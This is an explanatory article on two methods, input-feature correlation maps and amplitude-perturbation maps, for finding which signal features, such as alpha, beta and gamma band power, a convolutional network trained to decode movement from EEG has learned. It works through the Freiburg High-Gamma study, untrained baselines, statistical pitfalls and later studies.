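# Correlation maps and perturbation maps: two ways to find which signal features a convolutional network has learned

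## What does it mean to ask which signal features a network has learned?

Correlation maps and perturbation maps are two methods for testing whether a convolutional neural network, a type of machine-learning model common in image, sound and brain-signal analysis, has learned to extract a particular property of its input. *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization* (Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced both for networks that read the electroencephalogram (EEG), the recording of voltages that brain activity produces on the scalp. A correlation map (in full, an input-feature unit-output correlation map) shows how the property's natural values correlate with the outputs of units inside the network. A perturbation map (an input-perturbation network-prediction correlation map) shows how the network's prediction changes when the property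 is altered in the input.

Traditionally, a person chooses which features a computer program uses to tell left-hand from right-hand movement in an EEG, and so knows what the program has to work with. A feature is any quantity that can be calculated from the signal, such as the strength of a rhythm. A convolutional network instead receives the nearly raw signal along with the right answers, and training adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) until its own answers match. It is then hard to tell which features the trained network relies on. In the thesis chapter *Perturbation Visualization*, Schirrmeister notes that people's eyes may move along with their hands, so a network could pick up the eye movements instead of anything in the brain.

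### One second of signal

One second of voltage from a single electrode above the part of the brain that controls the right hand, measured 250 times a second, is a list of 250 numbers. In this invented example, the numbers trace a wave that repeats ten times a second. The wave swings 10 microvolts either side of zero for the first half-second, and only 4 microvolts for the second half, after the person has started tapping the fingers of the right hand. A ripple of 1 microvolt, repeating 80 times a second, is added to the wave throughout.

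A steady wave has the form x(t) = A·cos(2πft + φ), where f is the frequency in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz), A is the amplitude, and φ is the phase, which sets where the wave is in its cycle at time zero. Shifting the 10 Hz wave by 50 milliseconds, half a cycle, turns every peak into a trough. This changes almost all the voltages but leaves the amplitude the same.

A Fourier transform expresses any stretch of signal as a sum of such waves, with one amplitude and one phase for each frequency. The inverse transform rebuilds the voltages from these amplitudes and phases. In the example, the transform gives an amplitude at every whole number of hertz from 0 to 125. The amplitude at 10 Hz is 7 microvolts, the mean of 10 and 4. Neighbouring frequencies have smaller amplitudes, because a wave that shrinks halfway through is not a single pure wave.

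EEG researchers usually group frequencies into bands. The ones that matter for movement are alpha (7–13 Hz), beta (13–31 Hz) and high gamma (71–91 Hz). Alpha is the easiest to observe. *EEG resolutions in detecting and decoding finger movements from spectral analysis* notes that it appears at the back of the head when a relaxed person's eyes are closed and weakens when they open. Band power is the mean squared voltage after a filter removes everything outside the band. For a pure wave of amplitude A, this is A²/2, so alpha power in the example drops from 50 to 8 square microvolts when the tapping starts, while high-gamma power stays at 0.5.

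The envelope of a band-filtered signal is the smooth outline that runs along the tops of its waves. In the alpha band it starts near 10 microvolts, falls around the half-second mark and settles near 4. Unlike the single Fourier amplitude of 7, the envelope shows how the amplitude changes over time. Its square, averaged over a window, is twice the band power for a steady wave, and a constant factor does not affect a correlation. Schirrmeister and colleagues used this averaged squared envelope as their measure of power, as another chapter of Schirrmeister's thesis, *Decoding Movement-Related Brain Activity* (2022), explains.

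### From voltages to class scores

A convolutional filter is a short row of weights that slides along the signal. At each position, it multiplies the voltages beneath it by the weights and adds up the products. A unit is the output of one filter at one position.

A filter with 25 weights, spanning a tenth of a second, can be shaped like one full cycle of a 10 Hz wave. As the filter slides along the example, it gives a large positive output wherever it lines up with the slow wave and a large negative output 50 milliseconds later. The 80 Hz ripple cancels out. The filter has picked out the right frequency, but its output still depends on phase. Squaring the outputs and averaging them over a few cycles removes that dependence and leaves a number proportional to alpha power.

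Practical networks follow each filter with a nonlinear step, such as squaring, and often with pooling, which replaces a few neighbouring outputs with their mean or maximum. Each later layer's filters slide over the pooled outputs of the layer before, so a unit deep in the network depends on a longer stretch of the original signal than a unit near the input. That stretch is the unit's receptive field. In the main Freiburg network, the filters are ten steps long and pooling keeps the largest of every three outputs. The receptive fields at the four successive filtering stages are therefore 10, 39, 126 and 387 samples, or from 40 milliseconds to about a second and a half. A first-stage unit covers less than half of one 100-millisecond cycle of a 10 Hz wave, so a reliable measure of alpha power has to come from a later stage.

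EEG input consists of many simultaneous signals, one per electrode. Current from any one patch of brain spreads through the head and reaches many electrodes, and *Optimizing Spatial Filters for Robust EEG Single-Trial Analysis*, by Blankertz, Tomioka and colleagues, describes the resulting picture of brain activity as blurred. Spatial filters, which are weighted combinations of the electrode signals, partly undo the blur. The Freiburg network applies learned spatial filters directly after its first filters over time.

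In its final stage, the network computes a class score for each class. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 become probabilities of about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. Adding the same amount to all four scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a class's score can rise while its probability stays the same. In the Freiburg study, changes in a "prediction" are changes in the scores before the softmax.

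### The Freiburg study

The University of Freiburg group recorded 14 healthy people with 128 electrodes, in a shielded room designed for detecting faint high frequencies, and named the result the High-Gamma Dataset. In each trial, an arrow on a screen cued the person to tap the fingers of the left hand, tap the fingers of the right hand, clench the toes of both feet, or rest. Each person completed roughly a thousand four-second trials. The group trained a separate network for each person, using about 880 of that person's trials for training and the last 160 or so for testing.

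Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues cleaned the recordings very little. The networks received voltages, rescaled using a running mean and variance, from 44 electrodes over the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement. A preprint version of the study, *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for brain mapping and decoding* (2018), reports that they discarded only trials in which an electrode exceeded 800 microvolts. They kept trials with smaller artifacts because these might still hold useful brain signals, and they used their visualisations to check that the networks classified brain activity rather than artifacts. They also wanted to learn which features the networks used and, perhaps, to map the brain with trained networks.

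The baseline was filter bank common spatial patterns, a well-established method that had won several EEG decoding competitions. It splits the signal into frequency bands and, in each band, looks for the combination of electrodes whose variance differs most between two classes. It does this by choosing weights w that maximise Var(wᵀX₁)/Var(wᵀX₂), where X₁ and X₂ are the band-filtered signals of the two classes. A simple classifier then takes the logarithms of these variances as input. The variance of a band-filtered signal is its power, so the classifier receives only band power, and there is no need to ask whether the method has learned it.

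Schirrmeister and colleagues also built a "shallow" network that imitates this recipe, with squaring, averaging and a logarithm built in. Their deep network has none of those steps, which makes it more interesting to ask what it has learned. Its nonlinearity, the exponential linear unit, leaves positive values unchanged and compresses negative ones into the range between −1 and 0. A larger oscillation still produces a larger average, because the upward swings are kept and the downward ones shrink. The network could therefore learn to compute something like band power, but nothing in its design forces it to. The thesis chapter *Neural Network Architectures for EEG-Decoding* presents the deep design as attractive because this generality should let it capture a wide variety of features.

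The deep network classified 84.0% of test trials correctly, compared with 82.1% for the established method and 25% for guessing. These figures are averages over the participants of two datasets, the High-Gamma Dataset and a public dataset of nine people who only imagined moving. On the High-Gamma Dataset alone, the scores were 92.5% and 91.2%. These results are now old, and such comparisons are sensitive to how the networks are trained. In 2017, a much deeper "residual" network scored 1.1 points below the established method, but when Schirrmeister retrained it for the thesis with smaller starting weights and a newer training procedure, it scored 2.2 points above.

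The scores show that the deep network had found something informative in the signal, but they reveal almost nothing about what it was. Two methods can be equally accurate while using different features, and there were small signs of a difference here. The deep network confused the left hand with the feet in 13 trials, compared with 28 for the established method. Its overall lead was also statistically significant only when the input included frequencies below 4 Hz. Eye movements have most of their power in that range, and the authors suggest that band power may matter less there than other features of the brain signal.

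Band power was the obvious feature to test first. According to the review *An Impending Paradigm Shift in Motor Imagery Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, alpha-range and beta power over the motor areas falls before a real or imagined movement, and beta power rises again afterwards. The drop is brief for a single movement, but *Cortical sensorimotor activity in the execution and suppression* found that it persists as long as a rhythmic movement continues, and the Freiburg participants tapped and clenched for the whole four seconds. That suits the network's training, which used overlapping two-second windows that each carried the label of the full trial. Gamma power, by contrast, rises in bursts around the start of a movement. The review *Neural synchrony within the motor system* reports that this happens only on the side of the brain opposite the moving limb, in a small patch that depends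 on the body part. This prior evidence makes band power a good test case, because a map that showed it in the wrong place would cast doubt on either the network or the method.

### Related, encoded, used

"Has the network learned alpha power?" can mean three different things. The first is whether alpha power is related to the class in the data. The second is whether the network encodes alpha power, so that someone could read its value from the network's internal outputs. The third is whether the network uses alpha power, so that changing it while holding the input's other features fixed would change the class scores.

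Suppose a woman decides every morning whether to take an umbrella. The needle of the barometer in her hall is low on most rainy days, so its reading is related to the weather. She sees the needle on her way out and could report its position, so the reading is encoded in her head. But she decides from the radio forecast. If a child turned the needle overnight, she would notice the odd reading and still make the same decision, so she does not use the barometer. Anyone who only kept a diary of her mornings would suspect that she does, because the forecast and the needle both follow the weather, and so she tends to carry the umbrella on days when the needle is low.

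Other combinations are possible. Her neighbour has never looked at a barometer, so for him the reading is related to rain but neither encoded nor used. His son takes an umbrella on Tuesdays out of habit, so for the son the day of the week is encoded and used, even though it is unrelated to rain.

The same gaps can exist in a network. Suppose that a participant's eyes drift slightly in the direction of the arrow, and that a network learns to predict which hand is moving from the slow voltages the eyes produce. Alpha power over the left motor area still falls when the right hand moves, and the network's score for "right hand" rises on the same trials. The two would correlate strongly even though the network doesn't use alpha power.

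We can answer the first question without a network. Schirrmeister and colleagues correlated band power directly with the class labels and found the textbook pattern. Alpha power fell around the hand areas on both sides of the head during hand movements, more strongly on the side opposite the moving hand, and near the top of the head during foot movements. Gamma power rose in similar places.

Answering the second question requires access to the network's internal outputs. The raw voltages already determine the power in every band, and even an untrained network with random weights passes on part of that information. A network has therefore learned to encode a feature only if training made the feature easier to read from its outputs than it was in an untrained network of the same design. The correlation map addresses this question. The third question can't be settled by watching the network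 process ordinary recordings, because a feature can vary with the network's output without affecting it. Settling it requires changing the feature and seeing whether the output changes, which the perturbation map attempts to do with an EEG.

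## How does correlating feature values with unit outputs work?

A correlation map tests a guess, for instance that the outputs of some units in the network rise and fall with alpha power. Schirrmeister and colleagues calculated the power directly from the voltages and compared it with the unit outputs at the same moments.

### The calculation

The calculation starts with one electrode and one frequency band. A band-pass filter removes everything outside the band, and squaring the envelope of the filtered signal gives its power over time. The calculation uses power rather than the filtered voltage because the voltage of a 10 Hz rhythm, for example, crosses zero twenty times a second and would hardly correlate with the output of a unit that tracked the rhythm's strength.

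The next step is a moving average over a window exactly as long as the receptive field of the units under test, so that each average covers all the signal that reaches a unit and no other signal. In the invented recording, a 10 Hz wave shrinks from 10 to 4 microvolts after half a second, so its squared envelope drops from 100 to 16. Units at the third filtering stage have receptive fields of 126 samples, or about half a second, so the averaged value for them falls gradually from 100 to 16 over that time, passing 58 when half the window is past the change. For first-stage units, which have windows of 10 samples, the same drop takes 40 milliseconds.

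The recording then goes through the network. Because each filter slides along the signal, it produces a whole series of outputs u(t), which can be set beside the series of averaged power values p(t). The correlation between them is

r = Σ (p(t) − p̄)(u(t) − ū) / √[ Σ (p(t) − p̄)² · Σ (u(t) − ū)² ],

where p̄ and ū are the means and the sums run over every position in every trial, laid end to end. A correlation ignores scale and offset, which is convenient because unit outputs and square microvolts have no scale in common. Suppose that power takes the values 100, 58 and 16 at three positions. A filter with outputs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 has r = −1, and one with outputs of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 has r = −0.5.

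This gives one correlation for every combination of filter, electrode and band, which is far too many to draw on a picture of the head, so Schirrmeister and colleagues averaged the absolute values over all the filters in a layer. Without the absolute values, correlations of 0.8 and −0.8 with alpha power would average to zero, even though one could estimate alpha power from either filter's output. The sign of a single filter's correlation means little because the next layer can reverse it with a negative weight.

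The last step subtracts the same average for an untrained network. For electrode e and band b, with F filters in the layer, the value on the map is

M(e,b) = (1/F) Σ |r_trained| − (1/F) Σ |r_untrained|.

If the two filters above made up the whole layer, and their untrained counterparts had correlations of 0.4 and −0.2, the map's value would be 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45. The group map is the mean of M over all participants.

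### Why subtract an untrained network?

Feature values can correlate with unit outputs even before training. A filter with random weights passes some frequencies better than others, and because of the exponential linear units and pooling that follow, a stronger oscillation tends to produce larger outputs. Chance also raises the average absolute correlation, because positive and negative values of r don't cancel when their signs are dropped. For n independent pairs of unrelated numbers, the average |r| is about 0.8/√n, or 0.08 for a hundred pairs.

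Work outside the Freiburg group suggests that the untrained share can be very large. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) studies networks that classify events in a time projection chamber, a detector that records particle tracks. It used a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to a network's internal outputs. In all 16 combinations of architecture and task, the improvement from guessing the most common class to probing an untrained network with random weights was larger than the further improvement from training the network.

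Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, found something similar for large networks pretrained on big collections of EEG. They probed six models, one of them their own, alongside a randomly initialised twin of each. On sleep staging and emotion recognition, the random twin matched or beat the pretrained network for half of the models. When they tested their own model on imagined hand movements, a probe at an early stage scored 0.708, where 0.5 is chance, and a probe at the output scored 0.507. The random twin showed the same early peak, so training had not created it. Without the twin for comparison, the scores could suggest that the early layers had learned something useful that the later layers discarded.

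These studies probed for the task's answer, whereas a correlation map looks for a named feature. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) comes closer, since it tried to read chemical properties of 32,054 molecules from a network that designs drug candidates. On every property, probes of the untrained network scored within 0.036 of probes of the trained one. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Training had changed the network, because only the trained version could generate good molecules that chemists could make, but the probes were insensitive to the change.

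So a large M is evidence that training made band power easier to read, but an M near zero is poor evidence that training had no effect. Schirrmeister and colleagues describe subtracting the correlations for one untrained network per participant. Because random networks differ, averaging over several would make the baseline steadier.

### Results from the Freiburg network

For one participant, at an electrode over the right motor cortex, individual filters had large positive and negative correlations with power between 7 and 31 Hz, and somewhat weaker ones around 75 Hz. The average absolute correlation peaked in the alpha, beta and gamma bands. The filter bank covered 0 to 119 Hz, so the peaks could have appeared at other frequencies.

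The group maps cover the four convolution-and-pooling blocks of the deep network. Schirrmeister and colleagues compared them with their maps of the correlation between band power and the class labels. To make the power–class maps, they coded each class as a series that equals 1 during trials of that class and 0 otherwise, and correlated it with power averaged over the last layer's receptive field. The correlations with unit outputs grew from block to block, and their layout on the scalp came to look very similar to that of the power–class maps. The two kinds of map are similar only in where the correlations appear and how strong they are, because the power–class maps have signs and the unit maps don't.

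Band power emerges in the later layers, which fits the short receptive fields of the early ones. In *Hierarchical internal representation of spectral features in deep convolutional networks*, Hartmann, Schirrmeister and Ball (2017) altered the input to the same architecture and found, compatibly, that early layers were more sensitive to phase and later ones to amplitude.

### The class label as a rival explanation

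In the earlier example, the network tells the hands apart by eye movements. A unit in a late layer that signals "left hand" will correlate with alpha power, beta power, gamma power and anything else that differs on left-hand trials, whether or not the network uses any of them.

The size of this effect is easy to work out. Let y be 1 on left-hand trials and 0 on all others, and let the unit's output be u = a + b·y plus noise that is unrelated to the power p. Then

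corr(u, p) = corr(u, y) × corr(y, p).

The last factor is the power–class correlation at that electrode. The correlation map of a unit that encodes only the label is therefore the power–class map, scaled by how well the unit encodes the label.

Schirrmeister and colleagues recognised the problem and correlated the unit outputs with the class labels directly. They summarised each layer by the mean absolute correlation over all filters and classes, and also by the correlation of the best filter for each class, averaged over the four classes. The second measure would reveal a layer where only a few filters carry the class information. For both measures, they also computed the difference from an untrained network. The correlations rose almost linearly with depth.

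The authors treat this rise as another sign of the gradual progression in the maps, but the rival explanation requires the same rise. If later units encode the label better, the formula implies that their maps will converge on the power–class maps even in a network that ignores band power. The control shows how serious this problem could be in each layer, but doesn't remove it. The label could most easily have produced the late maps, which look the most convincing.

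If correlations are computed one class at a time, such as within left-hand trials, the label never changes and so cannot cause a correlation between alpha power and a unit's output. A partial correlation controls for the labels across the full data by removing the part of each series that they predict. With either method, a third quantity that varies within a class could still cause a correlation. For example, a participant who taps more vigorously on some trials might show both a deeper drop in alpha power and larger eye movements on those trials. A unit that responded only to the eye movements would then still correlate with alpha power.

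### Statistical pitfalls

**Correlated electrodes and bands.** Because the head blurs the signals, neighbouring electrodes record much of the same activity. Distant electrodes can also be correlated. *Perturbation Visualization* gives the example of alpha amplitude at C3 and C4, which lie over the left and right motor areas. Alpha and beta power also tend to fall together during movement. A unit that responds only to alpha power at C3 will therefore also show correlations at C4 on the alpha map and at C3 on the beta map.

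One remedy is to predict the unit's output from all the features at once. With 44 electrodes and three bands, this is a regression on 132 power values, and the coefficient for alpha at C3 reflects only what that value adds to the other 131. The method works badly when two features are nearly identical, because different ways of dividing the weight between them fit the data about equally well. A penalty on large coefficients keeps the estimates stable, but the division then depends partly on the penalty. Another remedy is to apply spatial filters that separate the underlying sources before the analysis. This reduces the overlap between features, and the map then refers to estimated sources instead of electrodes.

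Because the map shows absolute correlations, a bright spot can come from units whose output rises with alpha power, units whose output falls, or a mixture. Signed correlations for each filter, which Schirrmeister and colleagues plotted for their single-electrode example, show the direction. They are easiest to interpret at the final class scores, where a positive sign always means more support for that class. Averaging over filters can also hide a strong correlation. If one filter in a hundred has a correlation of 0.9 with alpha power and the rest have none, the average is 0.009. Reporting the best filter's correlation alongside the mean, as Schirrmeister and colleagues did for the labels, would reveal such a case, provided that the same is done for the untrained network.

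**Curved relations.** If a unit outputs 0, 1 and 0 when power is 16, 58 and 100, its output depends completely on power, but r is zero. Rank correlation, which replaces each value with its position in the sorted list, works for curves that always rise or always fall. A hump like this one needs a more flexible measure, such as a regression with curved terms or mutual information (how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other).

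Squaring the envelope can also let a few windows largely determine r, because a burst of muscle activity with ten times the usual amplitude has a hundred times the usual power. This matters for the Freiburg recordings, which kept all but the most extreme artifacts. Using ranks or the logarithm of power reduces the influence of these windows.

The trained network makes 625 predictions per trial, each from a two-second window shifted by one sample. Over 880 trials, that makes 550,000 predictions, but only two windows fit into a trial without overlapping, which gives about 1,760 non-overlapping windows. A standard error that treated all 550,000 predictions as independent would be roughly 18 times too small.

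The overlap makes chance correlations larger than the number of data points suggests, although it does not bias r in either direction on average. Taking absolute values turns these chance correlations into a positive floor of about 0.02 for 1,760 windows. Subtracting the untrained network's values removes the floor only if both networks' outputs are equally smooth over time. Their smoothness may differ because the Freiburg training procedure penalized differences between neighbouring predictions. This would matter mainly where the map values are only a few hundredths.

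A shuffling test pairs the power values from each trial with the unit outputs from a different trial of the same class, recomputes the map, and repeats this many times. The shuffled data keep the overlap, the smoothness and the link with the label, so none of these explains a correlation in the original data that is well above the shuffled ones. For claims about people in general, only the 14 participants count as independent cases.

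Reporting only the layer with the strongest result also inflates that result, because the choice partly favors layers that scored well by chance. Jeon and colleagues measured this effect for their probes. Choosing the layer by its score on the test data raised the apparent peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. Choosing the layer on separate data avoids this bias.

**Effects within and between trials.** Correlating over all the trials joined end to end combines two kinds of relation. Alpha power and a unit's output may rise and fall together within a trial, or trials with high average power may simply have high average output. For example, if a participant grows drowsy over an hour, alpha power may rise slowly while a unit's output drifts for an unrelated reason. The two would then correlate over the session even if they were unrelated within each trial.

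The preprocessing removes some of this drift. *Decoding Movement-Related Brain Activity* rescales each electrode's signal using a running mean and variance, which give the newest sample a weight of 0.001 and the previous estimate a weight of 0.999. At 250 samples a second, these estimates have a time constant of about four seconds, short enough to even out slow changes in overall amplitude. The rescaling wouldn't correct a gradual change in the proportion of the signal in the alpha band.

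Schirrmeister and colleagues point out that their method mixes within-trial and between-trial effects, and that separating them would be straightforward. Subtracting each trial's mean from both series leaves the within-trial relation, and correlating the trial means gives the between-trial one. Subtracting the means also removes any constant output that merely reflects the label. Shared timing can still produce a correlation, because the first window of each trial starts half a second before the cue, so power falls and evidence for the class builds up at the same time. Subtracting the average time course for each class removes this effect too.

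### Reconstructing band power from all the filters together

A network may spread a feature over many filters, so that no single filter tracks it closely. In *Spatiotemporal Convolutions on EEG signal*, Dixen, Heinrich and Burelli (2026) used the units together to predict band power. They mainly studied whether a network should filter over time and electrodes in separate steps or in one. They trained shallow convolutional networks, and hybrids that add a transformer (a network component that relates distant points in a sequence), on two public datasets of imagined movement.

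After training, they recorded the outputs of the 40 convolutional filters after pooling, and fitted a linear regression from these to each electrode's power in five narrow bands between 8 and 32 Hz. The measure of success was R², the share of the variation in power that the regression accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ (p − p̂)² / Σ (p − p̄)²,

where p̂ is the predicted power. At C3, R² was around 0.8 for 10–12 Hz and below 0.6 for 8–10 Hz. At Cz, on the top of the head, the lower band came out better than the higher one. Filtering in one step or two made no systematic difference.

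In the same study, the correlations for single filters centred almost exactly on zero, with standard deviations between 0.16 and 0.27 depending on the dataset and model. A filter with a correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in power. A map built by averaging such filters could show weak correlations even though the layer as a whole held most of the information.

Regression also makes the class label a less plausible explanation. If the filter outputs contained only class information, R² could not exceed the share of variation in band power that lies between classes. An R² of 0.8 would require that share to be at least 80%, which is unlikely for single EEG trials. Differences between people are a more serious concern, because Dixen and colleagues pooled nine participants per dataset and some people have much stronger alpha rhythms than others. Part of the 0.8 may therefore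 come from outputs that identify the participant. Fitting the regression separately for each person would show whether it does.

Dixen and colleagues conclude that the networks learned spectral features, but they report no untrained baseline. Their input contained only frequencies from 8 to 32 Hz, and random filters followed by a nonlinear step and pooling would already preserve much of the information about power in that range. The equal results for the two designs are as consistent with this explanation as with learning. They also do not report testing the regression on trials it had not been fitted to, and a regression with many inputs can seem more accurate than it is when tested on the data used to fit it. Correlated electrodes are also a problem, because outputs that follow power at a neighbouring electrode will also predict power at C3.

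A reconstruction that passed all these checks would still show only what information is available at one point in the network. The later layers may give the combination of recorded outputs that matches alpha power a large weight or none at all.

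## How does changing the input and watching the prediction work?

Schirrmeister and colleagues tested whether band power affects a network's predictions by altering the amplitudes in recorded trials and measuring how the class scores changed. If a network relies only on eye movements, small changes in alpha amplitude over the motor cortex should barely affect its scores.

### The algorithm

Schirrmeister and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform to every training trial, electrode by electrode. They added Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1 to every amplitude, left the phases unchanged, and used the inverse transform to turn the result back into voltages. They then ran the network on the original and altered trials and recorded the change in each class score. After 400 rounds, each with fresh noise, they correlated the noise with the changes in score.

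Let A(e,f) and φ(e,f) be the amplitude and phase at electrode e and frequency f in one trial, and let ε(e,f) be the noise. The altered signal at electrode e is

x′(t) = Σ [A(e,f) + ε(e,f)] · cos(2πft + φ(e,f)),

where the sum runs over all frequencies. The score for class c changes by Δs(c) = s(c, x′) − s(c, x), and the map's value is

r(e,f,c) = corr(ε(e,f), Δs(c)),

calculated over all trials and rounds. Averaging r over the frequencies in a band leaves one number per electrode and class, which is what a scalp map displays.

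In the invented second of EEG, recorded over the left motor area, the amplitude at 10 Hz is 7 microvolts. If the noise drawn for 10 Hz is +0.8, the amplitude becomes 7.8. In the rebuilt signal, the alpha wave then swings 10.8 microvolts either side of zero in the first half of the second and 4.8 in the other half, instead of 10 and 4. Both halves change because a Fourier amplitude describes the whole stretch of signal. A perturbation map can therefore show which frequencies affect the network's prediction, but not at what point in the signal they affect it.

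In the same round, every other frequency at this electrode, and every frequency at the other electrodes, also gets its own random number. With 44 electrodes and 126 frequencies, that makes 5,544 random numbers for one second of signal. If the score for "right hand" falls from 2.00 to 1.97, any of the 5,544 changes could have caused it, so we can learn almost nothing about alpha from a single round. Over four rounds, the noise at 10 Hz might be 0.8, −1.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and the changes in score −0.03, 0.05, 0.01 and −0.03. The correlation is −0.86, which suggests that more alpha at this electrode lowers the score for "right hand", although a correlation this strong could easily occur by chance in only four rounds.

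Real correlations are much smaller. Suppose that the score responds in proportion to each change, so that Δs = Σ gⱼεⱼ, where j runs over all combinations of electrode and frequency and gⱼ is the change in score per unit of amplitude. Because the random numbers are independent and all have variance 1,

rⱼ = gⱼ / √(Σ gₖ²).

The squared correlations add up to 1, so with 5,544 amplitudes a typical correlation is about 0.013. After one round over 880 trials, a correlation that small would be indistinguishable from noise, since chance alone produces correlations of around 0.034. With 400 rounds there are 352,000 pairs of numbers, and the chance level drops to about 0.0017.

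The formula also shows that r measures relative sensitivity. If every gⱼ were a hundred times smaller, the map would look the same, even though amplitude changes would hardly affect the scores. A perturbation map can therefore rank electrodes and frequencies within one network, but its values don't show how strongly the network depends on amplitude overall. The covariance between noise and score keeps that information because it isn't divided by the spread of the score changes.

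### Why random changes support a causal claim

Both methods compute correlations, but a correlation map uses the variation already in the recording, where alpha power varies together with beta power, eye movements and much else. A perturbation map uses noise from a random number generator, so the noise at 10 Hz is unrelated to the class, to eye movements and to the noise at every other frequency and electrode. A reliable correlation between that noise and the change in score can therefore arise only if the noise changed the score.

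Medical researchers assign drugs at random for the same reason. If patients choose for themselves, the healthier ones may choose the drug and then recover faster because they were healthier to begin with.

The class label alone could produce a correlation map, but it can't produce a perturbation map. Replacing the power p with the noise ε in corr(u, y) × corr(y, p) changes the last factor to corr(y, ε), which is zero apart from chance. Randomisation also separates electrodes with correlated signals, such as C3 and C4, because each gets its own noise. Overlapping windows aren't a problem either, because each trial gets new noise in every round.

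Subtracting the original score makes the estimate more precise by removing the large differences in score between trials. The causal argument holds without this step, since the noise is also independent of the original score.

The result describes only the network. It shows whether raising one amplitude, with the other amplitudes and all the phases fixed, tends to raise or lower a given score. It covers only the kind of change that the experimenter made. Schirrmeister and colleagues checked that accuracy on the altered trials stayed above 99.5% of its original level. A correlation near zero doesn't prove that the network ignores the feature, because if extra alpha raises a score on half of the trials and lowers it equally on the rest, the two effects cancel.

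### Reading the sign on a scalp map

A positive value at an electrode means that raising the amplitude there raises the score for that class, and a negative value means that it lowers the score. In Schirrmeister and colleagues' alpha-band example for the right hand, the values are negative over the left motor area and positive over the right one. Reducing alpha amplitude on the left would therefore raise the "right hand" score, and reducing it on the right would lower the score.

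The negative values match the drop in alpha over the left motor area when the right hand moves. The positive values on the right side are more surprising, because alpha also falls there in the recordings. The sign describes how the network combines its inputs, so a positive value does not mean that alpha rises. The value may be positive because the network uses one side to cancel noise that both sides share.

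Because the maps use scores instead of probabilities, an electrode could be positive for all four classes without affecting the network's choice between them. Subtracting the mean of the four scores before calculating the correlations would remove effects shared by all four classes.

### What the 2017 maps showed

Schirrmeister and colleagues first averaged the correlations over all electrodes to get a frequency profile for each class. For rest, the values were positive in the alpha and beta bands and negative in the gamma band. The three movement classes had negative values between 20 and 30 Hz. These signs match the known effects of movement on band power. But averaging signed values favours features that change the score in the same direction at every electrode. The alpha pattern for the right hand is negative on the left side of the head and positive on the right, so it largely cancels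 in the average.

Their overall profile avoids this problem by averaging absolute values over electrodes and classes, and it had clear peaks in the alpha, beta and gamma bands. For comparison, they trained the classical method, common spatial patterns, to separate pairs of classes using one narrow band at a time. Its accuracy peaked at similar frequencies. The deep network was thus most sensitive to amplitude at the frequencies where band power is most informative, although they had given it no information about which frequencies those were.

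On the scalp maps, the strongest values in all three bands lay where earlier research on movement would place them. In the gamma band, the hand classes had positive values on the side of the head opposite the hand, meaning that more gamma there raised the score for that hand. The paper describes this as the first such map of high-gamma activity from a decoder of scalp recordings. The gamma spots for hand movements were also much more focused than in the ordinary maps of power against class.

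Each of these scalp maps has its own colour scale, so a bright spot on the gamma map may represent a weaker correlation than a pale one on the alpha map. Readers can still compare how sharp the patterns are, because sharpness depends on each pattern's shape.

Tang and Zhang (2020), in *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation Neural Network for Motor Imagery EEG Decoding*, applied the same algorithm to a different network trained on the same recordings. For each person, the network learned from everyone else's labelled trials and that person's unlabelled trials, and it reached an average accuracy of 95.3%. Higher alpha or beta amplitude over a motor area lowered the score for the opposite hand, while higher gamma amplitude raised it. For rest, the values were mainly positive in alpha and beta and negative in gamma, as in the 2017 study. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on one architecture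 or on training a separate network from each person's own labels, though it could depend on the dataset.

### Would a network that had learned nothing give the same map?

Schirrmeister and colleagues subtracted an untrained baseline from their correlation maps but don't describe doing so for the perturbation maps. An untrained network would respond to the noise too. The peaks and plausible locations in the 2017 maps make it unlikely that the architecture alone produced them, but comparing them with maps from an untrained network would show how much the architecture contributed.

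*Beyond Flattened Tokens* (2026) made this kind of comparison with a newer type of EEG network, using networks trained on shuffled labels as the control. The control networks go through the same training but have no real relation between signal and class to learn. Each perturbation removed one of 22 electrodes, one 2 Hz slice of the spectrum, or one half-second patch, instead of adding noise. The measure was the average absolute change in the probability of the correct class, in percentage points.

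| What the perturbation removed | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| One electrode | 5.71 | 0.71 |
| One 2 Hz slice | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| One half-second patch | 0.56 | 0.21 |

With shuffled labels, the largest single effect fell from 22.5 points to at most 2.5, so most of the sensitivity to electrodes came from learning the task. The evidence is weaker for frequencies, because about a third of the already small effect remained. Deleting a patch probably had so little effect because the patches overlapped heavily. A new one started every 50 milliseconds, so most of a deleted patch's content remained in its neighbours.

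### Perturbing amplitudes and watching the inner layers

The same procedure works for any filter inside the network, with the filter's output in place of the class score. Hartmann and colleagues used it to find where in the Freiburg architecture filters become sensitive to amplitude. They averaged each filter's change in output over all positions in the signal, which separates filters that measure amplitude from those that only pass the wave along. If the alpha wave grows, the output of a filter that passes it along has higher peaks and deeper troughs, which cancel in the average. The output of a filter that measures amplitude changes in the same direction at every position, so the changes don't cancel.

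The first filtering stage showed little of this consistent sensitivity. It levelled off at the second stage for high gamma, at the third for beta and at the fourth for alpha. The length of the receptive fields may explain this, since in each band sensitivity levelled off at the first stage whose receptive field held roughly ten cycles or more. Receptive fields at the second stage last 156 milliseconds, which is about 12 cycles at 80 Hz but only one and a half at 10 Hz. Those at the third stage cover about 10 cycles at 20 Hz, and those at the fourth about 15 cycles at 10 Hz.

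### What a user computes

*Amplitude Perturbation Visualization*, a tutorial for the Braindecode software library, demonstrates the calculation on a public dataset of imagined hand movements. It trains the deep Freiburg design to tell left from right using recordings from 50 people. The trained network correctly classifies about 88% of trials from five other people.

The user removes the softmax from the trained network and writes a function that returns the class scores, averaged over the predictions within each window. The software takes this function, the training windows (450 samples each) and the number of rounds (12 in the tutorial). It returns an array of 64 × 226 × 2 correlations, one for each combination of electrode, frequency and class. Averaging over the alpha range (here 7 to 14 Hz) leaves 64 numbers per class, which the user plots on an outline of the head.

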